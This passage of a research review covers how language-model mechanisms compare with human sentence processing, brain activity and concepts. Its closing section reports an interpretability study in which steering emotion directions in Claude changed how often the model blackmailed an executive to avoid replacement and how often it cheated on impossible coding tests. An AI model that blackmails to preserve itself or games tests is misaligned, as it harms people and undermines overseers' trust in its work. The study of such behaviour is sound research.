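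But the three heads may not be specific to gaps. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the heads' output by up to 50%, the model generally became better at preferring grammatical filler-gap sentences to ungrammatical ones, but also improved on subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase or clause. They suggest that the heads may help process hierarchical structure more generally. Boguraev and colleagues had chosen agreement as a control because they expected it to use a different mechanism, and found little transfer to agreement. Both findings could be right if the same heads carry different information in the two cases.

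Kumon and Yanaka's evidence on frequency partly supports the original account. The mechanism for embedded questions had nearly reached its final strength after 4,000 training steps, while the mechanism for pseudo-clefts was still short of its own after 10,000. Both constructions ended up using the same heads.

In their later study of fifteen languages, Boguraev and colleagues found little evidence for the analogous pattern they expected, in which languages with more training text would supply mechanisms to languages with less. Languages that gave a lot of transfer also tended to receive a lot, and their grammar resembled that of many others in the sample. Each correlation is based on between 7 and 13 languages, so this pattern is tentative too. Frequency seems to affect how early a model learns a construction, but the evidence that it determines the direction of transfer is inconsistent.

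### Is the animacy effect about English, people or models?

The animacy effect has held up better. It appeared in all three Pythia models, and Desai and Nair also found it in a much smaller model trained on different text, where matching animacy raised the transfer score by 0.67. If people's grammar worked the same way, theories might have to let the meaning of a filler affect the dependency instead of treating every gap alike.

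A simpler possible explanation is that the sentences use different words. Boguraev and colleagues' examples contrast "I know who the man liked" with "I know that the man liked him", and "I know what the man built" with "I know that the man built it". The question word, verb and pronoun all change along with animacy, so a direction fitted to "who", "liked" and "him" might work less well on "what", "built" and "it".

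Kumon and Yanaka's results make this explanation plausible. They trained directions by the same method and tested them on sentences with new vocabulary and new templates. The directions transferred poorly, whereas activation patching gave consistent results on old and new sentences. Kumon and Yanaka also note that the animate and inanimate sentences in the original experiment shared some continuations, so even the mismatched condition wasn't a strict test of generalisation. The fifteen-language study included a test with new continuations. For filler-gap dependencies, the effects had the expected sign but were mostly not significant when compared with unrelated words as continuations.

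An experiment could separate animacy from vocabulary by comparing "I know which boy the man saw" with "I know which chair the man saw". The question word and the verb stay the same, so any remaining difference would be better evidence that animacy itself matters. Such sentences would also help show whether the effect depends on English having separate question words for people and things. Both studies that have measured the effect used only English.

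Structural priming is the obvious way to study whether the animacy effect exists in people. After hearing or producing a sentence, people tend to reuse its structure, and they do so more when the two sentences share a word, usually the verb. Psycholinguists call this increase the lexical boost. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the animacy effect may be a counterpart of it. The comparison is loose, because the lexical boost comes from repeating a word, not from using two different words that both refer to living things. It fits the vocabulary explanation at least as well as the one based on animacy.

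The existing human evidence concerns the expected result, that constructions share a mechanism. Desai and Nair cite several reading studies in which adults behaved similarly across filler-gap constructions. Morgan and Ferreira tested for a shared mechanism more directly in four experiments, by teaching English speakers artificial languages that used English words but put relative clauses before the noun, as in "the that hugged the bear girl". Some learners encountered only clauses in which the missing noun was the subject, and others only clauses in which it was the object. When asked to describe pictures that called for the other type, they consistently produced it, although they had never encountered it in the new language, so they had apparently learned a more general rule.

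This supports the idea that people have a shared representation, at least across types of relative clause and in adults who already knew the English ones. It does not bear on animacy. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people also carry a filler-gap dependency over from one construction to another more easily when both fillers are animate. A priming experiment could test this by presenting a question with an animate filler and then measuring how easily people process a cleft with an animate or inanimate filler, without repeating any content words. Equal priming for both clefts would suggest that the animacy effect is specific to the models or results from the method used to study them.

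For now, the animacy effect is a hypothesis about people. Boguraev and colleagues say the models may be noisy imitations of a human rule that ignores animacy, or the rule may be fuzzy in people as well. They say they can't tell which from their results.

### Two kinds of "and"

Boguraev and Mahowald's later study, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), produced a more specific proposal for linguistic theory. It examined syntactic islands, which are parts of a sentence that a filler can't normally come from. In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross proposed a general ban on taking a phrase out of one half of a pair joined by "and". The ban explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, but "I know what she looked down and saw" also breaks it and sounds fine. When 442 people rated 46 such combinations in an earlier experiment, their ratings were spread along a scale instead of falling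 into two groups.

Boguraev and Mahowald used 33 of these combinations to test 25 models. The more acceptable people found a sentence, the more strongly the models linked its filler to its gap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. Inside three of the models, directions learned from ordinary questions also worked on these sentences, and worked better on the more acceptable ones. The models seem to use their normal filler-gap mechanism here but block it to varying degrees.

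The researchers then searched for directions that control the blocking, using eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable combinations. To interpret one of these directions, at the word "and" in GPT-2, they measured where 100,000 short extracts from old books fell along it. Phrases in which "and" connects parts of one event, such as "crept up and stolen", fell near the acceptable end, as did uses of "to" and "for" that express purpose or consequence. Lists such as "meat and bread" fell near the other end, as did "or" and "nor".

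They concluded that "and" may have a graded meaning, from a purely logical connection to one that links actions, and that this could govern whether a filler can come from one of the two phrases it joins. Ross had already suggested that phrases like "went to the store and bought" aren't true coordinations, and in 2002 the linguist Andrew Kehler argued that what matters is whether the two events form a sequence, are cause and effect, or are merely parallel. They added that the difference may be a matter of degree and may lie in the word "and" itself.

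This comes closer to a new concept than anything in the original experiment, because the researchers had not labelled any uses of "and" in advance. But they inferred the pattern from lists of examples from one position in one layer of an old model, and they say they can't rule out simpler causes, such as whether the first verb takes an object. A basic classifier given only the first half of each combination could distinguish the eight acceptable ones from the eight unacceptable ones every time. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest a priming experiment to test whether people process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him" than like "drank whiskey and ate", but they have not run it.

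## Do mechanisms found in models predict how people process sentences?

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested whether a mechanism for subject-verb agreement found in a neural network could predict how people process sentences. None of the model studies of filler-gap dependencies went on to test people. They knew how the network carried "singular" or "plural" from a subject to a distant verb, so they worked out which sentences the mechanism should fail on and gave those sentences to 61 Italian speakers. The results confirmed one of their two predictions about people.

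### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found the mechanism in an earlier study, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They examined an LSTM, a type of network that was common before transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory in its units, each of which stores a single number. This one had 1,300 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The researchers switched off one unit at a time and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

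| Sentence type | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. These were the only units whose removal consistently reduced the network's accuracy to chance on the hardest sentences.

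An LSTM unit can hold on to a value because it has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every word. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value to keep, the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value to let in, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass on:

stored value = f × old stored value + i × candidate

output = o × tanh(stored value)

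The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Here is the plural unit processing "The boys near the car greet", with invented values that follow the pattern the researchers observed:

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

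At "boys", the unit clears its memory and stores −0.9, its code for a plural subject. At "car", the calculation is 1 × (−0.9) + 0 × 0.8, so the stored value stays at −0.9 despite the singular noun. The output gate then opens just before the verb, and the unit passes on tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72. The unit has negative weights to plural verbs and positive weights to singular verbs. If these were −2 and 2, it would raise the score of "greet" by about 1.4 and lower that of "greets" by the same amount.

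The gates need a signal that the subject's verb is still to come. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity tracked how deep each word was in the sentence's tree structure. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then its activity dropped sharply. It had unusually strong connections to the two number units, with the right signs to hold the forget gates open and the input gates shut.

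Ten other units in the network tracked number more simply. They registered whether the most recent noun was singular or plural, and updated at the next noun. They were enough to get the verb form right in "The boys greet", which is why removing unit 776 did little damage there.

### A sentence that should overload the mechanism

The long-range units can hold only one subject's number at a time, which is a problem when one long dependency sits inside another. In "The boys that the father near the trees watches know the farmers", for example, the outer dependency links "boys" to "know", and the inner one links "father" to "watches".

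The plural unit stores the number of "boys" and keeps its input gate shut until "know", so it can't store the number of "father". The short-range units do store the singular from "father", but they switch to plural at "trees". At the inner verb, both kinds of unit therefore favour the plural "watch", so the network should do worse than chance on "watches" but get "know" right. Without "near the trees", the short-range units would still store the singular at the inner verb, and the network would be more likely to predict "watches".

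For the experiment, Lakretz and colleagues moved from English to Italian, partly because the available Italian network handled nested sentences better. They found a similar mechanism in it. Its most important unit, number 815, coded singular subjects with negative values and plural subjects with positive values, so a single unit tracked both. They also trained 19 more Italian networks from different random starting points. On average, switching off the two most important units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. They found a similarly small mechanism for grammatical gender.

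They then compared four kinds of sentence. In two of them, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the network can finish one dependency before starting the next. The table shows the results for the inner (or second) verb when the two subjects differ in number. The examples are translations that show only the structure.

| Example | Expected of the network | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
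| The son says that the boy loves… | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy knows… | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| The son that the boy observes avoids… | No firm prediction | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids… | Poor | Worse than chance | More errors, slightly better than chance |

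### What the Italian speakers did

Psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, and a third contained a verb with the wrong number, as in the Italian for "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". The rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. The researchers counted each missed wrong verb as an error, so they could count errors on inner and outer verbs separately.

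The first prediction was that people would make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. People did, both when the inner dependency was long (p = 0.008 for the difference between the verbs) and when it was short (p = 0.02). If difficulty simply grew with distance, one would expect more errors on the outer verb, since it is always further from its subject.

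The second prediction was that lengthening the inner dependency would make these errors even more frequent. People did make more errors when it was long, but the increase in errors from mismatched subjects wasn't significantly larger. In the hardest condition, the network chose the wrong verb form on most trials, while people stayed just above chance (p = 0.028).

The confirmed prediction only modestly supports the idea that people use a similar mechanism, because other theories lead to it too. Lakretz and colleagues mention a model in which readers retrieve the subject from memory when they reach the verb. Under that model, people should also spend longer on inner verbs than on outer ones, which would fit with more errors on the inner verbs. The second prediction, which depended more specifically on a long-range store with almost no spare capacity, failed. Lakretz and colleagues suggest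 that the network and people may differ in degree, with the network able to handle one long dependency but not two, and people able to handle two but not three. This could be tested using sentences with three long dependencies, which their experiment didn't include.

A lack of training text doesn't easily explain the network's failure. It learned from about 80 million words, while the researchers estimate that a child hears fewer than 30 million in its first three years. Sentences with two long nested dependencies are rare in both the network's training text and the speech children hear.

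The case still counts as a tested prediction, even though only half of what the researchers predicted was correct. Testing Italian speakers taught them things they had not learned from the network, including where the speakers and the network differed. The 2019 paper also conjectured that the brain has separate long-range and short-range units for number. Counting the errors people miss can't confirm that, because a very different brain mechanism could produce the same mistakes.

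### The same failure in a different kind of model

Transformers also fail on some nested sentences, even though they can draw on any earlier word directly and don't rely on an LSTM's gated memory. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English versions of the nested sentences. With a short inner dependency, the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. Adding three words, such as "near the cabinet", pushed them below chance in one condition, where the outer subject was plural, the inner subject singular and the third noun plural, the same pattern as "boys", "father" and "trees". The English LSTM tested for comparison also failed on the opposite pattern.

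GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its failure doesn't show what current models can do. This study had no participants of its own, so "unlike humans" in the title refers to the Italian experiment.

Lakretz and colleagues could explain the LSTM's failure by its two number units, but they didn't know how GPT-2 computes agreement. GPT-2 may have developed a mechanism with the same limited capacity, or both kinds of model may fail because such sentences are rare in their training text. Either way, if different architectures can make the same mistake, finding a milder version of it in people doesn't show which mechanism people use.

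The GPT-2 study also shows that researchers can discover this failure from a model's outputs alone. Still, knowing the LSTM's mechanism helped researchers identify an unusual type of sentence in advance and explain why a longer dependency should be easier than a shorter one nested inside it. The mechanism also implied a second testable prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

### Where predictability stops explaining reading

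Most studies that compare language models with readers don't examine the mechanisms inside the model. Researchers calculate the surprisal of each word and check whether people slow down at the surprising ones, which they generally do. According to surprisal theory, surprisal also explains why complicated sentences are difficult, because readers keep several possible structures in mind and a word is hard to the extent that it forces them to revise the probabilities of those structures.

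In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal estimates. The models that produced the estimates included small transformers, LSTMs, and networks with built-in syntax or limited memory. Many of the test sentences were garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. In "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation", most people first take "the file" to be what the suspect showed. When they reach "deserves", they can tell that "the file" is the subject of a new clause. Adding "that" after "showed" prevents this misreading, so the researchers used that version as a control.

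They first used 40 ordinary sentences to measure how much each additional bit of surprisal slowed people down. They then applied the same rate to the difficult sentences. If surprisal explained everything, the predicted slowdown should have matched the real one. Averaged over three types of garden-path sentence, the differences from the controls were:

| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers | Largest model prediction |
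|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the critical word, when readers then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| The same, for the following word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back from the critical word | 92% | 8% |
| The same, for the following word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time including rereading, when readers looked back from the critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| The same, for the following word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

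Surprisal came close to predicting the delay when people kept reading, but failed to predict most of it when they looked back. The match in the first two rows is less exact than it looks, because the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the 17 ms effect runs from 6 to 27 ms). In one type of sentence, the delay on the following word was three times the prediction even when people kept reading.

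Larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects and so fitted people less well. Building in syntax or restricting memory made little difference. Even at 12.4 ms per bit, the highest rate the researchers could justify, surprisal would have to rise by about 34 bits to produce 419 ms of rereading, the low end of the estimate for the following word. The highest surprisal the model in question gave any word in the difficult sentences was 25 bits.

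The relationship between surprisal and reading time might also be curved, so that very surprising words take disproportionately longer to read. Timkey and colleagues ruled this out by comparing words with similar GPT-2 surprisal. For words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, the total reading time, including rereading, averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path ones. A curve based on surprisal alone would predict similar times for both.

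So a second process seems to begin when readers can't fit a word into the structure they have built. Timkey and colleagues leave open whether surprisal measures only the effort of recognising a word or also the effort of fitting it into that structure when this goes smoothly. Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal from a model's intermediate layers as well as its last one, and found that early layers matched early reading measures better. Timkey and colleagues doubt that this approach would close the gap for rereading.

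### Correlation without a mechanism

Lakretz and colleagues started with a sequence of steps inside a network and asked what would happen if people went through similar steps. Timkey and colleagues instead compared people with a number that the model outputs. Such a number can track human difficulty even if the model and people process sentences quite differently, because both respond to the statistics of English.

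In the 1960s, psycholinguists hoped to explain how hard a sentence was by counting the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. That approach is now widely cited as a cautionary tale, and Nair and Phillips (2026) think surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, could become another. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, they argue that a predictable word is easy for a language model purely because of probabilistic inference, whereas it may be easy for people for other reasons. Probabilities can show which words are unexpected, but not how people process them. Nair and Phillips suggest using language models' probabilities as one component of more detailed models of processing.

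Comparisons between brain activity and a model's activations are harder to interpret than output probabilities, which have a clear meaning. Usually, people read or listen to text while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in their brains. Researchers then give a language model the same text and fit a formula that predicts the response of each voxel, a tiny block of brain tissue, from the model's activations. If the formula also works on new text, they conclude that the activations contain information related to what the voxel responds to. The activations include so many numbers for each word that this information could be almost anything.

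The match between language models and brain activity could come simply from the words. Any system that distinguishes sentences about kitchens from sentences about war will match the brain to some extent, whether or not it represents how the words fit together. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) analysed brain recordings from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. They found that about 60% of the explained variation in brain activity came from features of words and word senses, and about 30% from syntax and semantic roles, such as who performs an action.

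*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) reviews further reasons for caution. Some studies have found strong correlations even with untrained transformers, whose connections are still random, so that part of the match can't come from learning. In others, shuffling the words of each sentence weakened the match only modestly. One analysis attributed most of what transformers could explain to two much simpler factors, word vectors that are the same in every context and the rate at which words were presented.

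### Who did what to whom

Fodor and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of words from those of structure. They wrote six sets of 18 sentences, with each set built around one sentence, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions changed a word or added details. Others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which has the same words but describes a different event. Thirty people read all 108 sentences four times each in a 7-tesla MRI scanner.

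The researchers compared patterns of similarity rather than predicting voxels. They measured how similar the brain's responses to each pair of sentences were, did the same for a model's representations, and correlated the two sets of values. Suppose brain activity for the cameraman sentence is more like the activity for "The cameraman sold the equipment to the director" than the activity for the version with swapped roles. If a model ranks these two pairs in the opposite order because the swapped version shares more words with the original, the correlation will tend to be negative.

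Across all 5,778 pairs, simply averaging the vectors for the words in each sentence did about as well as the transformers. This is the usual confound at work, since most of the sentences had different topics. The informative pairs were the 918 within the same set:

| How the sentence is represented | Correlation with activity in the brain's language areas | Correlation with people's similarity ratings |
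|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average result for five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Word vectors grouped by role (verb, agent and so on) | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |

The transformers did better than the average of word vectors but worse than the two methods that explicitly represent who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain is sensitive to roles and that transformers don't combine roles and words the way the brain does. For this test they averaged five transformers. Other researchers had adapted or further trained four of them for purposes such as comparing sentences, and the fifth was an embedding model from OpenAI. When they tried Llama 3, two early layers looked more brain-like than the rest, but the early layers also seemed to reflect sentence length and how similar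 the sentences looked on the screen.

The ratings in the last column came from 502 other people, who judged how similar the sentences were in meaning. These ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data either, so it is hard to draw a strong conclusion about the transformers from this measure. Fodor and colleagues suggest that comparing sentences side by side is a different task from reading them one at a time. Even the best correlation with the brain data, 0.070, was small.

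When asked directly to rate the sentence pairs, GPT-4 matched people's ratings better than any other method, with a correlation of 0.838, so the results don't show that language models fail to identify who did what. The researchers also used GPT-4 to assign the roles in their most successful representation.

*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both things can be true. In four language models, the overall similarity between the activations for two sentences didn't depend on whether the same person performed the action in both. Yet some attention heads reliably distinguished the roles. The models can evidently extract information about who did what, but it has little influence on their activations as a whole. A comparison of models with brains based on whole activations will therefore understate this information, and can't show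 whether the brain has anything that works like those heads.

### From a brain match to a hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders can make such comparisons more specific. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used data from eight people who listened to 200 sentences in a scanner. They replaced the activations of a small Google model with autoencoder features and added surprisal as a separate predictor. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the full activations did.

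They first tried the method on voxels that earlier research had already described. In voxels known to respond to difficult sentences, the features did not significantly improve on predictions from surprisal. Activity in voxels that respond to abstract sentences tended to rise with a feature for emotions and relationships and fall with one for places and scenes. One of the two features that most often predicted activity in the brain's language areas only tracked how many word-pieces a sentence had. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this was an indirect measure of rare words, which models split into more pieces.

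Lepori and colleagues then examined voxels that responded reliably to language but didn't fit the earlier descriptions. Among 160 of these, the same features could predict a group of 32, including features for pronouns, relationships and people taking part in events. They took the ten features that characterised this group and searched another 1,490 unexplained voxels for the same profile. In the five participants who had more than a few matching voxels, 143 of the 178 matches were in an area at the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes that other studies have linked to thinking about what people believe and want. Of the 86 voxels that the ten features predicted well but with a different profile, only 20 were there. The search used no information about location, which makes the clustering more convincing.

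This study used the features to describe the brain, which doesn't require the model and the brain to work alike. It produced a new hypothesis about particular patches of cortex, though psychologists already study the kind of content involved. The outline of the area came from scans of other people, and three of the eight participants didn't clearly show the pattern. Lepori and colleagues say the next step is to locate the area separately in each participant, with a task designed to engage it. They also suggest testing whether the features predict responses to new sentences written to activate chosen groups of voxels.

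## What have models' representations of meaning shown about human concepts?

People learn much of what they know about flowers by seeing, touching and smelling them. According to theories of grounded cognition, such experiences are part of the concept "flower" itself, so a learner with no senses or body could never fully acquire it. Others argue that language alone can convey most of a concept. People born blind, for example, understand colour words much as sighted people do. But blind people can still touch and hear things, so it's hard to tell how much of their knowledge comes from language. A language model trained only on text provides a cleaner test because it has no senses at all.

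Some studies of this question examine a model's activations. Others only ask the model questions and analyse its answers, as psychologists do with people. Both call their results the model's "representations", so it's worth checking which kind of evidence each study has.

### Rating words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used only models' answers in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models from 2023 to rate about 4,442 English words and compared the results with existing ratings by more than 4,000 people. Seven of the 18 rating scales had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. These included valence (how good or bad a word's meaning is) and arousal (how exciting it is). Six scales were about how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell, and five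 were about actions with different parts of the body.

GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, correlated with people at 0.90 on valence but only 0.38 on actions with the foot or leg. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports median correlations for GPT-3.5 of 0.64 on the first seven scales and 0.35 on the other eleven. GPT-4's were 0.77 and 0.57.

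People also disagree with each other, so the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individuals less than those individuals agreed among themselves. They found no evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the action scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and action cases. The researchers suggest that people may write less about movements, or that knowledge of movements may depend more on making them.

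GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. The more closely people associate a scale with vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. It explained 26% of the variation in improvement between two Google models, PaLM and the newer, image-trained Gemini. But newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't be the only way to improve ratings.

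The wording of the questions matters too. When the researchers asked models how much they experienced something by smell or movement, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience it, which turns the task into predicting what people would report. A model could do this well even if its own concept of a flower had no sensory content.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found that it makes a large difference whether a model rates a word or describes it freely. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", someone might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories (senses and movement, emotions and inner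 states, social life, and verbal associations) and calculated each category's share of the responses to each word.

Across 293 words, the average correlation between a model's shares and people's was at most 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did not reliably do better. The human responses in this experiment were originally in German, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result (0.37 compared with 0.92).

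When the same models rated words directly on similar dimensions, the best of them came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look inside two Gemma models and found features that tracked categories such as the senses and social life. Strengthening these features made the models list more properties from those categories. So the models have the information but don't use it as people do when they describe a word freely. This makes high rating scores weaker evidence of human-like concepts.

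### Choosing the odd one out

Ratings only measure the dimensions that researchers have thought of. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead derived the dimensions from simple choices. Their data were again mostly the models' answers. On each trial, GPT-3.5 read descriptions of three objects and chose the one least like the others. Google's Gemini Pro Vision did the same with photographs. Each model made about 4.7 million choices among 1,854 objects, matching a set of trials that 12,340 people had already completed with photographs.

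An algorithm then gave every object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, that best predicted these choices. The similarity of two objects comes from multiplying their weights and adding the results, and the object outside the most similar pair is the predicted odd one out. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "red":

| Object | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|
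| Strawberry | 2 | 2 |
| Banana | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 3 |

The strawberry's similarity to the banana is 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4, and its similarity to the fire engine is 2 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. The banana and the fire engine score 0. The strawberry and the fire engine are the most similar pair, so someone with these weights would pick the banana as the odd one out. Without the "red" dimension, the strawberry and the banana would be the most similar pair, and the person would pick the fire engine instead.

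People and models differed in a similar way. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people. 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. Only the human set had dimensions for red, white and black. The models split some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear.

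GPT-3.5 worked from dictionary-style definitions, while people looked at photographs, so its results don't show that it lacked information about the colours of things. Du and colleagues note that language models' choices became more human-like when the descriptions of the images were more detailed. Gemini's lack of colour dimensions is better evidence of a difference from people, because its input included the photographs.

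A model's choices are also a loose guide to its internals. For the open model Llama 3.1, the similarities implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.55 with the similarities between its activations. For the image features of Qwen2-VL, another open model, the correlation was 0.38. Both models' choices were closer to human judgements than their internals were, though Llama's were only slightly closer (0.51 against 0.49).

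The study mainly recovers dimensions already known from people. Headwear and vegetables are familiar concepts, and Du and colleagues point out that people may group vegetables under food when they compare objects.

### Categories, typical members and compression

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used only the internal activations of more than 40 models for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The items came from classic experiments in the 1970s in which people judged how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

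The researchers grouped each model's activations into clusters and compared these with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Simple word vectors that predate large language models did about as well, so much of this category structure seems to be present in how words are distributed in text.

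The models did much worse on typicality. If "robin" is a better example of a bird than "penguin", its activation should be closer to that of "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's judgements was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word.

Shani and colleagues then asked how efficiently each set of categories compresses information. Their score is

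L = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + (1/n) Σ (distance of each item from the centre of its category)²

where n is the number of items and n_c is the number in category c. The part in brackets measures how finely the categories divide the items, in bits. The last part measures how much detail is lost by treating members of a category as alike. A low score means an efficient compromise between the two. Clusters formed from models' activations always scored lower than human categories, and the researchers conclude that models favour compression while people keep more nuance.

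The way they calculated the scores may explain part of this gap. Suppose a model places "sparrow" at 0 on a line, "penguin" at 6, "salmon" at 8 and "trout" at 10. Grouping them as birds and fish makes two pairs, which takes 1 bit. The average squared distance from the centres is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 5, so L is 6. The clustering method would instead group the penguin with the fish and leave the sparrow on its own. That takes 0.8 bits and gives an average squared distance of 2, so L is about 2.8.

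The second grouping scores better because the method chose it to minimise distances between the same activations. Human categories will usually score worse, even if people's own mental representations are just as efficient, because the score measures distances in the model's space rather than in people's. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it too depends on which representations the researchers examined, since a word on its own may not reveal much of what a model has learned.

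Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, also examined models' internals, but gave the models definitions instead of single words. After a few example definitions paired with words, a model was given a definition such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had to produce "moon". With 24 examples, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters produced the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers used the model's activation at the end of the definition as its representation of the concept.

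Similarities between these activations correlated with people's ratings of word similarity at up to 0.78, compared with 0.46 for the older word vectors. They also predicted 52% of people's choices in the odd-one-out task with photographs, compared with 43% for the older vectors and 33% for guessing. The model received only definitions, so text must carry some information about which objects people find similar when they see them.

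Across 67 models, those that did better on the definition task tended to arrange concepts more like the 70-billion-parameter Llama did. Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language without grounding in the real world. That conclusion fairly describes similarity relations among everyday objects, but it goes further than the evidence on sensory features supports. The contrast with Shani and colleagues' results suggests that models have more fine-grained structure than single words reveal.

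### Emotion concepts

Emotions are a good test of what researchers can learn from a model's internals, because psychologists already have a simple description of how people's emotion concepts relate. These concepts differ mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal. "Terrified" and "sad" are both unpleasant, for example, but "terrified" has higher arousal.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. In each story, a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. To find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in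 emotionally neutral text.

The directions responded to meaning as well as to vocabulary. When a user described feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, changing only the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg made the "terrified" direction more active in later layers.

The 171 directions varied most along a line from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this line had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and positions along the next line of variation had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they expect a much simpler model of word meanings to show something similar. They treat the result, which is recovery in this report's terms, as a check that the directions make sense.

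What the directions did to the model's behaviour was less predictable. In one test, the model played an AI assistant that learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers added a small amount of an emotion direction to its activations, or subtracted it, and counted how often it resorted to blackmail:

| Change to the activations | Blackmail |
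|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% |

They used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" direction and about 70% when they strongly amplified it. In some transcripts with the direction amplified, the model cheated without using any emotional language, so the direction can affect decisions without affecting the tone of the text.

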